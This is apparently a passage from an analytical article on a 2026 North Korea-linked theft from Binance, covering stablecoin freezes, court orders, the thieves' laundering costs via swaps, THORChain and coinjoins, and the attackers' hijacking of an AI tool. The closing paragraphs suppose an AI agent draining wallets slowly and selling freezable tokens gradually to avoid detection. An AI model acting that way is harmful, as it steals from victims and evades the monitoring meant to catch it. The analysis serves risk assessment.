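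The same tokens can appear in several announcements. An issuer may freeze them, a court may then forbid anyone to move them, and prosecutors may later seek their forfeiture, which would make them government property. The department has started forfeiture proceedings over about $1.17 billion. Bureaucracy Times notes that this money was already under restrictions, so it shouldn't be added to the $2.9 billion.

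Circle has agreed with the prosecutors that, if they win, it will create new tokens to replace the frozen ones. The government could then pass the replacements on to the victim.

Binance has also gone to court. Malinga (2026) reported in *Binance secures order to freeze stolen $6.5bn crypto* that a court in the Abu Dhabi Global Market, a financial centre with its own courts, had authorised a freeze on assets worth up to $6.5 billion. The court has secured far less than that. According to CoinLab's *Abu Dhabi court* (2026), the court told 18 firms, including Circle and World Liberty Financial, to keep the stolen tokens frozen, and set another hearing for 1 December.

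The order makes it harder for those firms to release tokens they have already frozen. It could also help Binance claim funds that reach a company willing to obey the court, but it can't move bitcoin out of a wallet whose key is in North Korea.

### What it cost other people

Binance halted withdrawals, and on 30 October customers still couldn't withdraw two of the affected currencies, SOL and XRP. Some customers who had borrowed to trade couldn't deposit the extra funds they needed as prices moved, so the exchange closed their positions at a loss. Binance says it has since replaced the stolen customer assets with its own money, but that alone wouldn't cover losses from these forced closures.

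The attackers put 300 million USDT into JustLend, a lending platform that pools its users' deposits. Tether could have blocked the pool's address, but that would also have locked up honest users' tokens.

Mistaken freezes are also a risk. Some Tether customers say the company charged them a fee to return frozen tokens. A bank customer can often complain to a regulator, but someone who bought USDT from a stranger may have no contract with Tether.

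### The price of leaving freezable tokens

The attackers knew the freeze was coming. Chainalysis describes how they moved $500 million of stablecoins into a wallet that they used for swapping tokens. In nearly 20 minutes they exchanged $325 million of it for ether worth $285 million. They lost

(325 − 285) / 325 ≈ 12%.

Novaknown reports that the attackers received about 122,300 ether in the same trade. The market price was then between $2,300 and $2,350. At those prices they lost between 11.6% and 13.4%, so 12% is a reasonable estimate.

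They paid more on Aave, a lending platform, where they deposited 60 million USDT and borrowed about 19,760 ether, worth some $46 million. If they never repay the loan, they will in effect have sold the $60 million deposit for $46 million, a loss of about 23%.

Bitquery, another analytics firm, estimated that the attackers lost $119 million to bad prices. That estimate is about three times the loss on the $325 million swap, probably because it covers other trades too. About half of the $119 million went to traders and bots that profit from price differences. The professional traders who filled the attackers' orders kept only about $6.7 million. The trades were open to anyone with fast software, so people could profit from them without working with the thieves.

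### Larger sums and patient holders

The 12% is the cost of selling $325 million in about 20 minutes. It does not apply to every sum, because a large sale pushes the price down further than a small one.

A simple model of an automated exchange gives a rough idea of how the loss grows. Suppose a pool holds stablecoins worth X and ether of equal value, and sets prices so that the two quantities multiplied together stay constant. Someone who sells stablecoins worth D then loses this share of their value:

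D / (X + D)

For the loss on $325 million to be 12.3%, X has to be about $2.3 billion. The table applies that figure to other sums.

| Sold at once | Share lost |
|---|---|
| $5 million | 0.2% |
| $50 million | 2% |
| $325 million | 12% |
| $1 billion | 30% |
| $2.6 billion | 53% |

The larger losses in the table are especially uncertain because the real attackers used several trading systems, and other traders brought in more ether as the price moved. Still, selling all the stablecoins that issuers later froze would probably have cost the thieves a great deal, whereas an AI operator could probably move $5 million out of freezable tokens at very little cost.

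Selling slowly brings a better price, but only a seller who isn't about to lose the tokens can wait. If nobody has complained about an operator, the issuer has no reason to freeze its tokens, so the operator can sell a little each day at close to the market price. The thieves had to sell quickly because everyone could see which wallets held the money.

Once the thieves held ether and bitcoin, they could wait. They later exchanged some of these coins through THORChain, a network that swaps currencies between blockchains without identity checks. AsiaOne's *North Korean launderers turn to little-known crypto services to move Binance haul* (2026), a Reuters story, reports estimates of more than $600 million in swaps and up to $1 million in fees for THORChain. By these estimates, the fees were less than 0.2% of the amount swapped, not counting any losses from bad prices.

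Thieves also risk a fall in prices while they wait. Just after the theft, TRM Labs counted more than 420,000 ether and 18,270 bitcoin in the attacker's hands, worth about $2.4 billion. Some weeks later, CoinLab listed ether at $1,596 and bitcoin at $58,410. At those prices, the same coins would be worth about $1.7 billion, a paper loss of more than a quarter. Any holder of cryptocurrency faces this risk, and prices could just as well have risen, so the loss is weak evidence of how well the freezes worked.

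### Where the rest went

Most of the stolen bitcoin and ether didn't move for the first nine days. EconoTimes' *Elliptic Traces $175 Million in Binance Theft Into Bitcoin (BTC)* (2026) reported that by 7 November the thieves had converted about $175 million of other assets into roughly 2,300 bitcoin. The bitcoin they had stolen directly and nearly all of the ether in their main holdings were still in place.

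The pace then picked up. By 22 November, Elliptic had traced $149 million in bitcoin to "coinjoins", which combine several people's coins in one transaction to hide where each came from. Another $2.35 billion was still in wallets linked to the attack. A few days later, the amount traced to coinjoins had reached $342 million.

These amounts may overlap, because the thieves could have swapped some money through THORChain and then sent it to a coinjoin. Elliptic also warns that the THORChain total may include the same funds more than once. Even if no money was counted twice, $600 million is only about a sixth of the roughly $3.7 billion that nobody had frozen.

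The Bybit thieves moved much faster, turning more than 80% of the stolen ether into bitcoin in under two weeks, much of it through THORChain. In April 2025 Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, said that investigators could still trace about 69% of the money and had lost track of about 28%. Novaknown says that more than $1 billion eventually became untraceable. Tracing alone recovered little of the money because investigators can't block bitcoin transfers, even those they can trace.

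On 31 October 2026 the FBI published a list of the Binance attacker's addresses and asked cryptocurrency services, including the people who run THORChain's computers, to block them. THORChain states that it doesn't censor transactions. Chad Barraford, one of its founders, said that 98% of its trading was unrelated to crime and that criminals would go elsewhere if it closed.

Barraford may be right that they would find another service, but it might be smaller and more expensive. The claim that nobody can stop THORChain's trades is also doubtful. After the Bybit theft, a few of its operators voted to halt ether trading and others quickly reversed the vote, so the operators seem able to stop trades if enough of them want to.

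### Exchanges as exits

Bitcoin in a private wallet can pay for some things directly, including some computing services. At $2.50 per chip per hour, $2.4 billion would rent about 110,000 high-end AI chips for a year. But no seller could provide that much computing without noticing where the coins came from, and North Korea also needs to pay suppliers who want ordinary money.

The thieves therefore still have to find a buyer for the coins. In late November, researchers said the launderers were moving closer to cashing out, and Elliptic said they would still need somebody such as an over-the-counter broker, who arranges private sales. This suggests that the launderers had turned little of the haul into cash by then, although no public figure exists. Ari Redbord of TRM Labs told Reuters that the laundering could take months or years. The theft equals about a sixth of North Korea's estimated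 annual output, so even a small part would be valuable.

*2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2026) found that laundered funds tended to end up at a few large trading hubs, regardless of the route they took. An exchange that holds customers' coins can freeze bitcoin as easily as USDT, because the customer no longer controls the key. EconoTimes' *Tether and Circle Froze About $2.4 Billion in Binance Theft Funds* (2026) cites Redbord's view that further recoveries depend on finding the money at exchanges in time.

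An earlier theft suggests that freezing stolen cryptocurrency may recover little of it. Hackers took $100 million from the blockchain company Harmony in June 2022, and much of the money didn't move for months. When it did, Elliptic alerted the exchanges Binance and Huobi, which froze $1.4 million, according to The Record's *Binance, Huobi freeze some cryptocurrency stolen in $100 million Harmony hack*. Waiting hadn't made the coins safe for the thieves to deposit, but the exchanges caught only 1.4% of the original sum on that occasion.

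Exchanges also have to be willing to check. Binance pleaded guilty in November 2023 to operating without basic safeguards against money laundering. ICIJ, an international network of investigative journalists, found that Binance went on to process hundreds of millions of dollars linked to major criminal groups. Binance now depends on other exchanges to do better.

### The part AI played

Futurism reported in November 2026 that Binance's investigation described months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of one of the exchange's AI tools. Ori Segal, a security executive, told The Jerusalem Post that the AI tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI.

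AI's role in the laundering is less clear. Radar Digital reported that by 3 November Elliptic had identified 12,000 wallets and more than 40,000 transactions, but had found no evidence that AI agents were making the decisions. Agents can be hard to spot on a blockchain, but an ordinary script can send 40,000 transactions in five days, so this volume was possible without them.

A more capable AI might not have kept many more of the stablecoins from being frozen. The attackers were already selling about $16 million a minute, and selling faster would have worsened the price. It could have made a bigger difference by delaying detection. Tether and Circle froze the money within about 40 minutes because Binance saw its wallets emptying and asked for help. If an AI agent took $50,000 a day from the same wallets, Binance might take weeks to notice. By then the agent could have sold the stablecoins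 at almost no cost.
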